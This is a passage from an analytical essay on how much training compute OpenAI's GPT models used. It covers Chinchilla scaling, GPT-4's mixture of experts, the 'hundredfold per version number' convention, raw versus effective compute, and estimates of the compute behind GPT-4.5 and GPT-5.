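Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of text moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run so that the model can settle. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every run and treated losses from partway through as the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than a run scheduled for that length would have achieved. Many of their models were also very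 small. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from the early stages of training.

To test the new advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored higher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. This was a single comparison at large scale, and the team saw signs that its own formula might also overestimate the best model size at higher compute.

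By these results, a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on about 4 trillion tokens, not 300 billion. OpenAI could therefore use more than ten times GPT-3's compute without adding parameters. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the full 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would train a dense model with about 420 billion parameters on 8.4 trillion tokens. Scaling up from GPT-3 by the older advice would have produced a model with almost 4 trillion parameters, trained on less than a trillion tokens.

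GPT-4 was trained on about 46 tokens for each active parameter, more than even the new rule suggested. This does not mean OpenAI got the balance wrong, because Hoffmann and colleagues worked out their rule for dense models and there is no simple way to apply it to a mixture of experts. The rule also gives the lowest loss only for a given training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, and ignores running costs.

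### Why OpenAI used a mixture of experts

A mixture of experts let OpenAI give GPT-4 ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 while keeping the compute per token low. If every token had passed through all 1.8 trillion parameters, training on the same 13 trillion tokens would have taken more than six times as much compute.

Dense models were becoming very expensive. SemiAnalysis calculated that training one with a trillion parameters on the amount of text Hoffmann and colleagues recommended would cost about $300 million on A100s. Training one with 10 trillion would cost about $30 billion and take a million A100s more than two years. The larger model has ten times the parameters and trains on ten times the tokens, so it needs a hundred times the compute.

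Patel and Wong thought the cost of running the model mattered even more. A dense model has to read all its parameters from memory to generate each token. They calculated that even a server with eight H100s could not do this fast enough for a trillion-parameter model to generate 33 tokens per second for one user. A mixture of experts reads only some of its parameters for each token, although a server handling many users at once may still need to read most of the experts.

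The design was not certain to work well at this size. Hoffmann and colleagues had cited research suggesting that its advantage over dense models shrank as models grew.

### What people expected

Many people expected GPT-4 to be far larger. In 2021 Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* that it would have about 100 trillion parameters, and the number spread widely online. Training a dense model of that size on just the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3 would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about nine times the estimate for GPT-4. Training it on the amount of text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended would have taken more than 10³⁰ FLOP.

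Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a much better forecast at an online meetup the same year, when he said that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3 but would use much more compute. If the leak is right, his claim about size held for the active parameters, which grew by 60%, but not for the total. He spoke months before the Chinchilla results came out in March 2022, so OpenAI may have found out for itself that its models needed more text.

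Some outsiders accepted the hint. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forecast written in early 2023, assumed that GPT-4 would be about the size of GPT-3 and would be trained on around 4 trillion tokens. Its central estimate was 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 18 times GPT-3's compute. The forecast allowed for 2,000 to 15,000 A100s, so its main error was probably underestimating how many chips OpenAI had.

### When did the step happen?

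OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 34 months after it published GPT-3 in May 2020. But GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and OpenAI then spent about seven months testing and adjusting it. August 2022 was 27 months after GPT-3's publication. The two training runs ended somewhat more than 27 months apart, because GPT-3 had also finished training before its release, on a date OpenAI did not give.

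A run of 90 to 100 days that ended in August 2022 must have started around May, after the Chinchilla results came out, though OpenAI would have settled much of the design earlier.

### GPT-3.5

OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on its new supercomputer as a test run before GPT-4. The first models based on it appeared in 2022, and it became widely known through ChatGPT that November. OpenAI did not publish the model's size or training compute.

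GPT-3.5 came much closer than GPT-3 to matching GPT-4 on some tests, but was far behind GPT-4 on others. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. On a simulated bar exam, OpenAI placed GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 in the top 10%. When people compared answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without knowing which was which, they preferred GPT-4's on 70% of prompts.

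These scores are weak evidence of how much compute GPT-3.5 used. Chinchilla came within three points of GPT-3.5 on MMLU with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, twice GPT-3's total. Google's U-PaLM scored 70.7% with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's total. GPT-3.5 could have used either amount, or an amount outside that range if its training data or methods were unusually good or bad. The midpoint between GPT-3 and GPT-4 on a logarithmic scale is also about eight times GPT-3's compute, close to the tenfold increase that people later associated with a half number, but this midpoint is not evidence of what OpenAI used.

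## How a new number came to mean a hundredfold

OpenAI does not seem to have written down a rule for numbering its models. The hundredfold convention comes from interviews, a talk and a video. Most of the clear statements date from December 2024 to April 2025, about two years after GPT-4 came out, when OpenAI was explaining why it called a model GPT-4.5.

### Who stated the rule

Estimates of how much training compute grew between GPT models were circulating before anyone from OpenAI tied that growth to the names. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that forecast AI progress by counting orders of magnitude. He estimated that training compute had grown by about two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold, from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and by 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but he did not present this as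 a rule for naming models.

Bob McGrew, who had recently left his post as OpenAI's chief research officer, made the connection in a podcast interview that December. According to the translated transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Former OpenAI Chief Scientist* (2024), he said that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, stands for a hundredfold increase. Before the next full step, people should expect a model with only a tenfold increase, just as GPT-3.5 had come before GPT-4. He was counting effective compute, which includes gains from better methods as well as extra arithmetic. Better algorithms might contribute a factor of 1.5 to 3, and the rest had to wait for new data centres.

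Altman spoke to students at the University of Tokyo on 3 February 2025, according to the university's *UTokyo hosts OpenAI's Sam Altman for talk event with students* (2025). He said that when OpenAI only did pretraining, "each GPT number was exactly 100x, or not exactly but very close", and that the company had internally got to about 4.5.

GPT-4.5 came out on 27 February. Asked in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025) why it was not GPT-5, Chen answered that OpenAI tries to keep its names in line with past trends. He said that, as with the step from 3 to 3.5, the company could predict the gains from an order of magnitude more compute combined with efficiency improvements, and that the new model matched what a 4.5 should be. His comparison is a rare hint from OpenAI that GPT-3.5 took roughly ten times GPT-3's compute, though the remark is loose.

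On the same day, Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company a year earlier, stated the best-known version of the half-step rule. He wrote that each increase of 0.5 in the version number means roughly ten times more pretraining compute.

In April OpenAI released a video in which the GPT-4.5 team discussed the training run. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes an unnamed participant as saying that they "kind of used the convention" of a hundredfold increase for each major number. By September 2025 the rule was common enough to appear in a footnote to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which notes that OpenAI had historically scaled training compute by around 100 times with each whole number, and that GPT-5 was an exception.

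These sources counted compute in three different ways. Altman and Karpathy meant pretraining, and Epoch AI meant the whole final run. McGrew and Chen included efficiency gains, which makes the rule easier to satisfy. A hundredfold step in effective compute needs only 33 times as many FLOP if better methods supply a factor of 3, or 67 times as many, which is also the usual estimate for GPT-4, if they supply a factor of 1.5.

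### A policy, a target or a pattern?

The evidence for a planning target is fairly good. Patel and Wong reported in 2023 that OpenAI had wanted a hundredfold increase for GPT-4. *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, describing the GPT-4.5 team as "aiming for another 10x jump".

The hardware probably influenced that target. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the video, the project began about two years earlier, when the team knew that a big new cluster was coming. In the summary, the team also discusses whether known methods could get them to GPT-5.5. No such model existed, so they were using the version number as a unit of scale.

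The rule has weaker support as a naming policy. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees who said that OpenAI originally intended the model, code-named Orion, to be GPT-5. It never showed the across-the-board improvement expected of GPT-5, and OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in December 2024, in an article excerpted in *GPT 5*, that the project was "officially called GPT-5". Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 probably began as an attempt at GPT-5.

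If OpenAI set out to train a model with ten times GPT-4's compute and called it GPT-5, it did not base the name on compute. Chen's account can still be true, because he was explaining how the company justified the final name, while the former employees were explaining how the name had changed. OpenAI could cite the convention as a respectable reason for choosing the smaller number, whether or not that was its real reason.

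There is no sign of a rule for the earlier models. GPT-2 took perhaps 24 times as much compute as GPT-1, and in 2020 people described the step to GPT-3 in parameters. OpenAI probably took very large steps deliberately, found that two of them were close to a hundredfold, and later used that as a yardstick for a model that was hard to name. If so, the hundredfold increase was a target by the time of GPT-4, a naming convention by February 2025, and out of use by August, when GPT-5 arrived.

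### Testing the rule on two steps

Only two steps fit the rule, so there is little to test it on. GPT-3 took about 160 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 67 times as much as GPT-3. Compute therefore grew by a factor of about 10,500 over the two steps, a geometric mean of 102 per step. Altman's "very close" is right on average, although each step was off by a factor of about 1.5, the first above a hundred and the second below.

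The average looks more solid than it is. GPT-3's compute, the one well-documented number, cancels out:

average step = √(GPT-4's compute ÷ GPT-2's compute)

The average step depends entirely on the compute estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-4. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many passes GPT-2 made through its training text, and the figures for GPT-4 come from a leak. If each estimate could be off by a factor of 2, the average step could be anywhere from about 51-fold to 205-fold. Including the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 lowers the central estimate to 63-fold.

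Two steps are weak evidence for a general rule. If they were random draws from a process with a typical step size, and both ratios were known exactly, the textbook 95% range for the typical step, calculated on a logarithmic scale, would run from about a halving of compute to about a 23,000-fold increase. OpenAI's steps were not random draws, but the two ratios alone give almost no information about the size of a third step. Anyone who expected another hundredfold increase was relying on what OpenAI's staff said or on a theory of why the company took such steps.

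Neither the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 nor the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was close to tenfold or a thousandfold, even at the edges of the plausible ranges. The steps also don't fit steady yearly growth. If compute had grown at a constant rate between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-4, it would have risen about 17-fold in the 15 months to GPT-3 and about 600-fold in the next 34 months to GPT-4. OpenAI evidently spaced its whole-number versions by the increase in compute rather than by time. These estimates can't show whether it was aiming for a hundredfold increase rather than 70-fold or 150-fold.

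Some estimates of compute already assume the rule. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, for instance, uses the hundredfold increase between one GPT and the next as evidence for how much compute GPT-4 took. An estimate made this way will always confirm the rule. The figure of 67 comes from leaked details of the hardware, so it doesn't depend on the rule, though the same leak is the source for OpenAI's aim of a hundredfold increase.

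### Why a hundred?

The main argument for counting in hundredfolds is that people barely notice smaller steps. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%, while a hundred times lowers it by 21%. In a passage quoted in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025), Karpathy recalls a hackathon where people looked for prompts on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5, and clear examples were hard to find. He had the same impression when he tested GPT-4.5 two years later, with everything a little better in ways that were hard to point to. Altman said that each hundredfold increase had brought something major and new.

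But even what was probably a half step could bring an obvious improvement on the right test, as GPT-4's jump over GPT-3.5 on the bar exam showed. By the time of GPT-4.5, OpenAI also had its own reasons to promote the value of tenfold increases. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* quotes the company's claim that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities".

The half step follows from the logarithmic scale. Two tenfold increases make a hundredfold, so ten is halfway to a hundred in the sense that matters here. As a formula, with v for the version number:

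compute(v) = GPT-4's compute × 100^(v − 4)

When Altman's Tokyo remarks reached online forums, one commenter thought "about 4.5" could mean 10 times GPT-4's compute if the scale was logarithmic, or 50 times if it was linear. Everything OpenAI's staff said later that month and in April points to 10 times.

One argument against treating a version number as a unit of compute is that OpenAI also uses the names to sell its models. The name "GPT-5" served as a promise to customers and investors long before the model was released. Epoch AI recalls that many people had expected a model of that name as early as November 2023. In March 2025, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) rejected the official number, arguing in *OpenAI just released GPT-5* that GPT-4.5 was GPT-5 under another name.

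OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out in 2024 under a name outside the GPT series. McGrew considered it a next-generation model, equivalent by various measures to a hundredfold increase over GPT-4, and thought people had missed this because it was not called GPT-5.

That advance came from reinforcement learning, which the convention did not count. Altman told the Tokyo audience that much smaller reasoning models were reaching scores on many benchmarks that he would once have expected only from a GPT-6. When OpenAI announced GPT-4.5, it described pretraining and reasoning as complementary approaches to scaling. A single number for pretraining compute describes a model well only while pretraining is the main thing that changes. Altman spoke of the hundredfold rule in the past tense.

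### Counting forward to GPT-6

None of this stopped people from using the unit to look ahead. Starting from about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, the formula assigns an amount of compute to models that nobody has built:

| Version number | Multiple of GPT-4 | Compute the number would stand for (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 10 | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 100 | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 5.5 | 1,000 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 6 | 10,000 | 2 × 10²⁹ |
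| 8 | 100 million | 2 × 10³³ |

In April 2025 Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of AI companies' compute, used the figure for a "GPT-6" to dispute a forecast by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Todd had written of companies spending tens of billions of dollars on clusters that could train a GPT-6-sized model in 2028. Nesov priced the run on a rack of NVIDIA chips planned for 2027, each rack performing 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in the BF16 number format:

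2 × 10²⁹ FLOP ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s × 40% × 4 months) ≈ 30,000 racks

At about $12 million per rack, including everything around it, the system would cost $360 billion. A "GPT-8" would need 10,000 times as much compute. Nesov estimated that it would cost $450 trillion, several times the world's annual output, even assuming chips became eight times cheaper by then.

Small changes in the unit compound over two steps. A "GPT-6" would need 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP if the unit is the 67-fold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and about 5 × 10²⁹, more than 5 times as much, if it is the 160-fold step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The smaller system would cost about $160 billion and the larger about $900 billion.

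Others applied the unit to hardware. Altman had said in Tokyo that Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, would have about 100 times the computing power of OpenAI's current computer. The commenter who had puzzled over "4.5" concluded that this would bring OpenAI to around GPT-5.5. That conclusion holds only if OpenAI uses the same share of the new machine for one training run as it did of the old one, for the same length of time.

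### Effective compute, the rival unit

Todd's answer to Nesov was that he had been using a different unit. He counted a generation as 500 times more effective compute, rather than 100 times more raw compute. Effective compute multiplies the FLOP in a run by an efficiency factor:

effective compute = m × C

Here m is how many times more compute an older method would have needed to get the same result. A run with 20 times the FLOP of its predecessor and methods five times as efficient counts as a hundredfold increase. If raw compute grows a hundredfold per generation, methods must also improve fivefold to reach Todd's figure of 500.

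In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner had estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude over the two steps from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or about 180-fold to 1,000-fold per step. McGrew's hundredfold falls below that range, although he too was talking about effective compute. It is also hard to reconcile with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, in which raw compute alone grew about 160-fold on the central estimate. GPT-2's training compute would have to be near the top of its plausible range for a hundredfold increase to include any gain from better methods.

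Todd's trajectory put the cost of a training run at $6 billion for GPT-6 in 2028, $130 billion for GPT-7 in 2031, and a couple of trillion dollars for GPT-8 in 2034. The cost rises about 22-fold from GPT-6 to GPT-7, so cheaper chips and better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 23. Todd's figures cover a single run, while Nesov's $360 billion was for a whole system that would stay in use afterwards. If a company spreads that cost over three years, the share for a four-month run is about $40 billion. Nesov's forecast for GPT-6 is then roughly 7 times Todd's, rather than 60 times.

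Nesov left efficiency out because it does not change what a given number of FLOP costs. He also doubted that most efficiency gains survive at larger scale. Some improve only particular abilities, which are not worth a special effort in a bigger model. Others depend on a kind of data that runs out. Still others are only apparent, because researchers compare the losses of two designs while the learning rate is still high, and the advantage disappears by the end of training. Hoffmann and colleagues had traced the older scaling advice partly to the same mistake. Nesov's example of a gain that lasts was the mixture of experts, even though it makes poorer use of limited data.

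His guess was that methods improve by about 1.5 times a year, counting only the lasting gains. Over three years that makes 3.4 times, so a generation with 100 times the raw compute would have 340 times the effective compute, which is not very far from 500. Todd granted that raw compute is the more objective measure, but thought a forecast should still include some progress in methods, because the compute needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling. I think their views are more compatible than the tone of the exchange suggests, since Nesov's unit measures the compute a run uses and Todd's comes closer to measuring how capable the resulting model is.

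### When raw and effective compute come apart

The difference between raw and effective compute depends on the models being compared. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* compares GPT-4.5 with DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models from 2025 that took 100 to 200 times less raw compute. The Chinese models send each token through a smaller share of their parameters, which makes each FLOP roughly twice as effective. They may also have trained on more text than was ideal for their size, which would offset part of that gain. The estimated gap in effective compute is 70-fold to 140-fold, so the choice of measure makes little difference in this comparison.

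In September 2026, *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, from the coding-model company Magic, described a model that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. Magic spent about $0.5 million and used around half of GPT-3's pretraining compute, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the DeepSeek model.

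Magic measured how well each model predicted text kept out of the training data, such as private code and recent research papers. It trained models at several sizes, fitted a curve of loss against compute, and used the curve to estimate how much compute its own recipe needed to match each rival model. The multiplier over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 48 on private code and 45 on research papers overall. Within mathematics, it was 21 on research papers and 127 on step-by-step solutions.

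So a single run can have many values for effective compute. By raw FLOP, the version formula would put Magic's model just below GPT-3. Multiplying the FLOP by 21 would make it GPT-3.6, and multiplying by 127 would make it GPT-4.0. Those numbers use DeepSeek's methods as the baseline. Measured against OpenAI's 2020 methods, which were much less efficient, the model would rank higher still.

As Nesov had warned, Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones. But the gains that Magic kept, from tens of changes to the design, training method and data, held up across a roughly thousandfold range of compute. The largest run used ten times as much compute as the one that matched DeepSeek, and it beat all the openly available base models that Magic tested. It still used less than a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, so it is an open question whether the full multiplier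 would hold in a run of GPT-4's size.

### Generations at other companies

Outside OpenAI, a new whole number doesn't represent a fixed increase in compute. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, seems to think of a generation as a tenfold increase. In February 2025, Nesov recalled Hassabis saying on a podcast that ten times was a good number because a step of that size already brings enough engineering problems. This is a listener's paraphrase, but Nesov's estimates for Google's models are consistent with it. He put Gemini 1.0 Ultra at about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Gemini 2.0 at 6 to 9 × 10²⁶, an increase of 8-fold to 11-fold. The Gemini 2.0 estimate assumes that Google used two or three of its largest clusters, which it had not confirmed.

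Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3. A member of its team said Grok 3 used ten times as much compute, while Musk said 15 times, possibly counting chips rather than FLOP. Either increase would be about half a version number under OpenAI's convention.

Meta's training compute varied even within a generation. Llama 3 70B took about 8 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, and Llama 3.1 405B took almost 50 times as much as Llama 2 70B.

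## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, 2023 to 2025

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* points out that every model OpenAI released in the two years after GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4. That changed in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, which probably used 10 to 15 times GPT-4's pretraining compute. GPT-5 followed in August and, on the best available estimates, used only about a fifth as much compute as GPT-4.5.

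### How much compute GPT-4.5 took

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's total training compute, and wrote in its announcement only that it had scaled up compute and data and improved the model's architecture and optimisation. In the system card, a safety report that accompanies a new model, OpenAI (2025) called GPT-4.5 its largest language model, "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". Taken literally, this means that OpenAI got more out of each FLOP, which does not require using more FLOPs. It may have been a clumsy way of describing a tenfold increase in compute. The same sentence described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model", and Kahn reported that OpenAI deleted that line hours later.

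Karpathy wrote, in notes quoted in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, that the model "saw 10X more pretraining compute than GPT4". He no longer worked at OpenAI, so he may have had the figure secondhand, but it matches the tenfold jump the training team said it was aiming for.

The hardware points to a slightly larger increase. In a comment on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, Nesov assumed a cluster typical of 2024:

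100,000 H100s × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 40% utilisation × 3 months ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 15 times GPT-4's total. The chip count is an assumption. Epoch AI considered anything from 40,000 to 100,000 H100s plausible, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. It thought the run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. Epoch AI used these ranges to estimate the run's cost, but they can also be used to estimate its total FLOP, assuming Nesov's figures for chip speed and utilisation.

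| Basis for GPT-4.5 | Working | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's statement | 10 × GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10 |
| Nesov's cluster | 100,000 chips, 3 months | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 15 |
| Epoch AI's ranges, low end | 40,000 chips, 90 days | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 6 |
| Epoch AI's ranges, middle | 63,000 chips, 122 days | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 13 |
| Epoch AI's ranges, high end | 100,000 chips, 165 days | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 27 |
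| Nesov's cluster, 8-bit arithmetic | as above at twice the speed | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 30 |
| Test scores | Epoch AI's fitted curves | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 |

The low and high ends each combine two unlikely values. If the errors in chip count and duration are independent, a range of about 7 to 22 times GPT-4 is more realistic. The middle values come to 185 million chip-hours, six times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and would cost about $370 million at $2 per chip-hour.

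The number format could change the compute estimate by a factor of 2. According to the blog post *Hidden messages from OpenAI GPT 4.5 announcement*, the team said in the launch video that it trained the model aggressively at low precision. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second in the 8-bit format FP8 as in the 16-bit format BF16. If the whole run used FP8, Nesov's cluster would have performed about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, though each would have been less precise than those used to train GPT-4.

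Epoch AI's estimate from test scores is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter of the middle hardware estimate. The gap is within the method's 90% error range, which extends to a factor of 5. The choice of comparison models may explain part of it. Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models that used compute at least as efficiently as the Llama 3 family, so the method would underestimate the compute of a less efficient model. The hardware estimate is the better guide here.

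Guesses about GPT-4.5's size do not narrow the range. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the nonprofit Ai2, suggested in the newsletter post *GPT-4.5: "Not a frontier model"?* that five times GPT-4's parameters and twice its data would give ten times the compute. He put the model at 5 to 7 trillion parameters, with about 600 billion active. But 600 billion active parameters and 26 trillion tokens, twice the leaked figure for GPT-4, would take only 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 4.5 times GPT-4's total. Nesov started from compute instead and calculated that 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would best suit a model with about 830 billion active parameters and 7 trillion in total, which implies about 100 trillion training tokens.

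### Training across several clusters

According to Deciphr AI's notes, the GPT-4.5 project began about two years before OpenAI released the team's video in April 2025, and the team planned for roughly a year before training began. That fits Epoch AI's guess that training started in May 2024. The team did several very large trial runs and checked that each improvement still helped as the models grew. One participant said the project took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

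No single cluster had enough chips, so the team trained the model across several. Tootoonchian, the system architect, said they could not have done this with the software they had used for GPT-4. The chips process different parts of the same batch of text and have to combine their results before each parameter update, so a slow connection or a broken chip can hold up the whole run.

Using several clusters makes the hardware estimate less certain. Epoch AI's chip count relies heavily on one site, so it is too low if other sites contributed many chips. But slow links between sites would have reduced utilisation, perhaps to well below 40%.

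The run began with many problems unsolved. New hardware fails often in its first months, and at one stage the team's status tracker projected a finish about two years away. Engineers brought the date forward by fixing faults while the model trained. One bug caused a crash only once every hundred or thousand steps, so it would have been easy to ignore. When the team voted on the likely cause, the fewest votes went to the correct answer, a simple summation function in PyTorch. Fixing it also resolved several problems that had seemed unrelated.

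Tootoonchian said the next tenfold increase would require fault tolerance. GPT-4.5 had been at the limit of what the old system could handle, and he wanted the network to work around faults so that the training software didn't have to.

The other obstacle was data. Compute had mostly been the limit up to GPT-4, but with GPT-4.5 some kinds of data became the tighter limit. People learn from far less text than language models do, and the researchers hoped to close some of that gap through a series of improvements of 10% or 20% each. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend about 3.2 times as much data for ten times the compute. Learning as much from the original amount of text would take six or seven improvements of 20%, or about twelve of 10%.

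### A lukewarm reception

GPT-4.5 was expensive and slow. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million tokens of output, which was 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o, its standard model at the time. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* reports that the model took 112 seconds to draw a pelican on a bicycle. The price was closer to that of the original GPT-4, which cost $30 and $60, or twice that for a version that could handle longer text. As Lambert noted, OpenAI had since cut its prices about tenfold, and customers had got used to the lower prices.

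OpenAI published test scores for GPT-4.5 beside those of GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
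| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, by a wide margin on factual recall, science and mathematics. But o3-mini, which was far cheaper, did much better at mathematics and programming. Altman had warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks".

Tests of writing and conversation gave mixed results. In OpenAI's comparisons, testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of prompts, depending on the kind of request. Karpathy posted pairs of answers online without saying which model had written them, and GPT-4o won four of the five votes, though five prompts are too few to support a firm conclusion. Lambert suspected that OpenAI had used GPT-4.5 to train the then-current version of GPT-4o, so the two models may not have been independent.

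Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called GPT-4.5 "a nothing burger", but the training team said that people had liked the model much more than they expected. OpenAI may still have been disappointed for commercial reasons. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the news site Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic, which would have been "a big disaster" (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*). About six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers.

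### Did the extra pretraining help?

GPT-4o was a poor baseline for measuring what GPT-4.5 had gained from ten times GPT-4's compute, even though it was the obvious model to compare. GPT-4o already benefited from the two years OpenAI had spent improving its data and post-training.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used Meta's Llama 3 models for a cleaner comparison. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so training methods had little time to change between them. The analysis fitted a relationship between pretraining compute and test scores, then extended it to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, its estimate of GPT-4.5's pretraining compute. GPT-4.5's scores matched or exceeded the predictions.

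A second calculation started from GPT-4 instead. It assumed that training methods had become four times as efficient each year, so two years of progress combined with ten times the compute gave 160 times the effective compute. The expected scores were about the same.

This is fairly good evidence that pretraining still improved models at about the usual rate. It would be stronger if the compute figure were more certain and post-training did not affect the scores. In a reply to the article, one reader noted that post-training had become more effective over the years and perhaps more focused on the tests. Only someone with access to the models before post-training could separate its effect from that of pretraining.

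The result is also compatible with Epoch AI's low estimate from test scores, because comparing a model on the Llama 3 line with more efficient models would underestimate its compute.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, doubted that GPT-4.5 was on trend. In an online discussion, he argued that the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had astonished people and made new tests necessary, while the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 amounted to moving about halfway up one benchmark. He also noted that OpenAI had barely announced its most expensive model and soon shelved it. He argued that if OpenAI had given GPT-4.5 the same post-training as its other models, ten times the compute had added little, and if it had not, he wanted to know why. If the model was too slow or costly to turn into a reasoning model, he considered that a serious drawback of scaling up.

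Ord thought the loss was probably still falling as the scaling laws predicted, but that the improvement was worth less in practice. He wrote that a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes would keep getting better at predicting its text without becoming much more useful. GPT-4's training data already included most of the valuable text, so adding more Reddit comments would not help much.

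Before GPT-5 came out, Nesov argued that GPT-4.5 suffered from being compared with newer models. Some of these were probably trained on about 30,000 H100s, a cluster four times as fast as GPT-4's, so GPT-4.5 had only about three times their compute. Under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, tripling compute lowers the loss by only about 5%. Nesov thought people could learn little from such a small step about the much larger increases that companies could make by 2030.

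Nesov also had an answer to Ord's question about reasoning. A model with 7 trillion parameters needs about 7 terabytes of memory, even in an 8-bit format. The best widely available NVIDIA servers held 1.5 terabytes, so the model had to be split across several of them, which made long chains of reasoning slow and expensive. The newer GB200 racks held 13.7 terabytes each and were only starting to arrive in large numbers. He suggested that GPT-5 might turn out to be a reasoning model of this size, running on the new racks.

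Another participant replied to Ord that GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, which measures practical work, and that OpenAI had simply found that additional spending would achieve more in reinforcement learning. Post-training and the software around the model also affect SWE-bench scores, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining either.

The evidence favors Nesov's view that pretraining still made models more capable. Ord's point about OpenAI's priorities is harder to answer, because a larger model can be better and still not be worth its cost when there is a cheaper way to improve, which is how OpenAI arrived at GPT-5.

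### Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, again without a compute figure. Epoch AI estimated that it took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and probably less than 10²⁶. Its researchers assumed an amount of pretraining, then added reinforcement learning worth between 10% and 200% of that amount:

training compute = pretraining × (1 + r), with r between 0.1 and 2

At a total of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, pretraining would account for 4.5 × 10²⁵ if r is 0.1 and 1.7 × 10²⁵ if r is 2. For a fixed amount of pretraining, raising r from 0.1 to 2 multiplies the total by 2.7. Both pretraining figures fall within Epoch AI's earlier range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, so GPT-5 could have been a model of similar scale with much more reinforcement learning.

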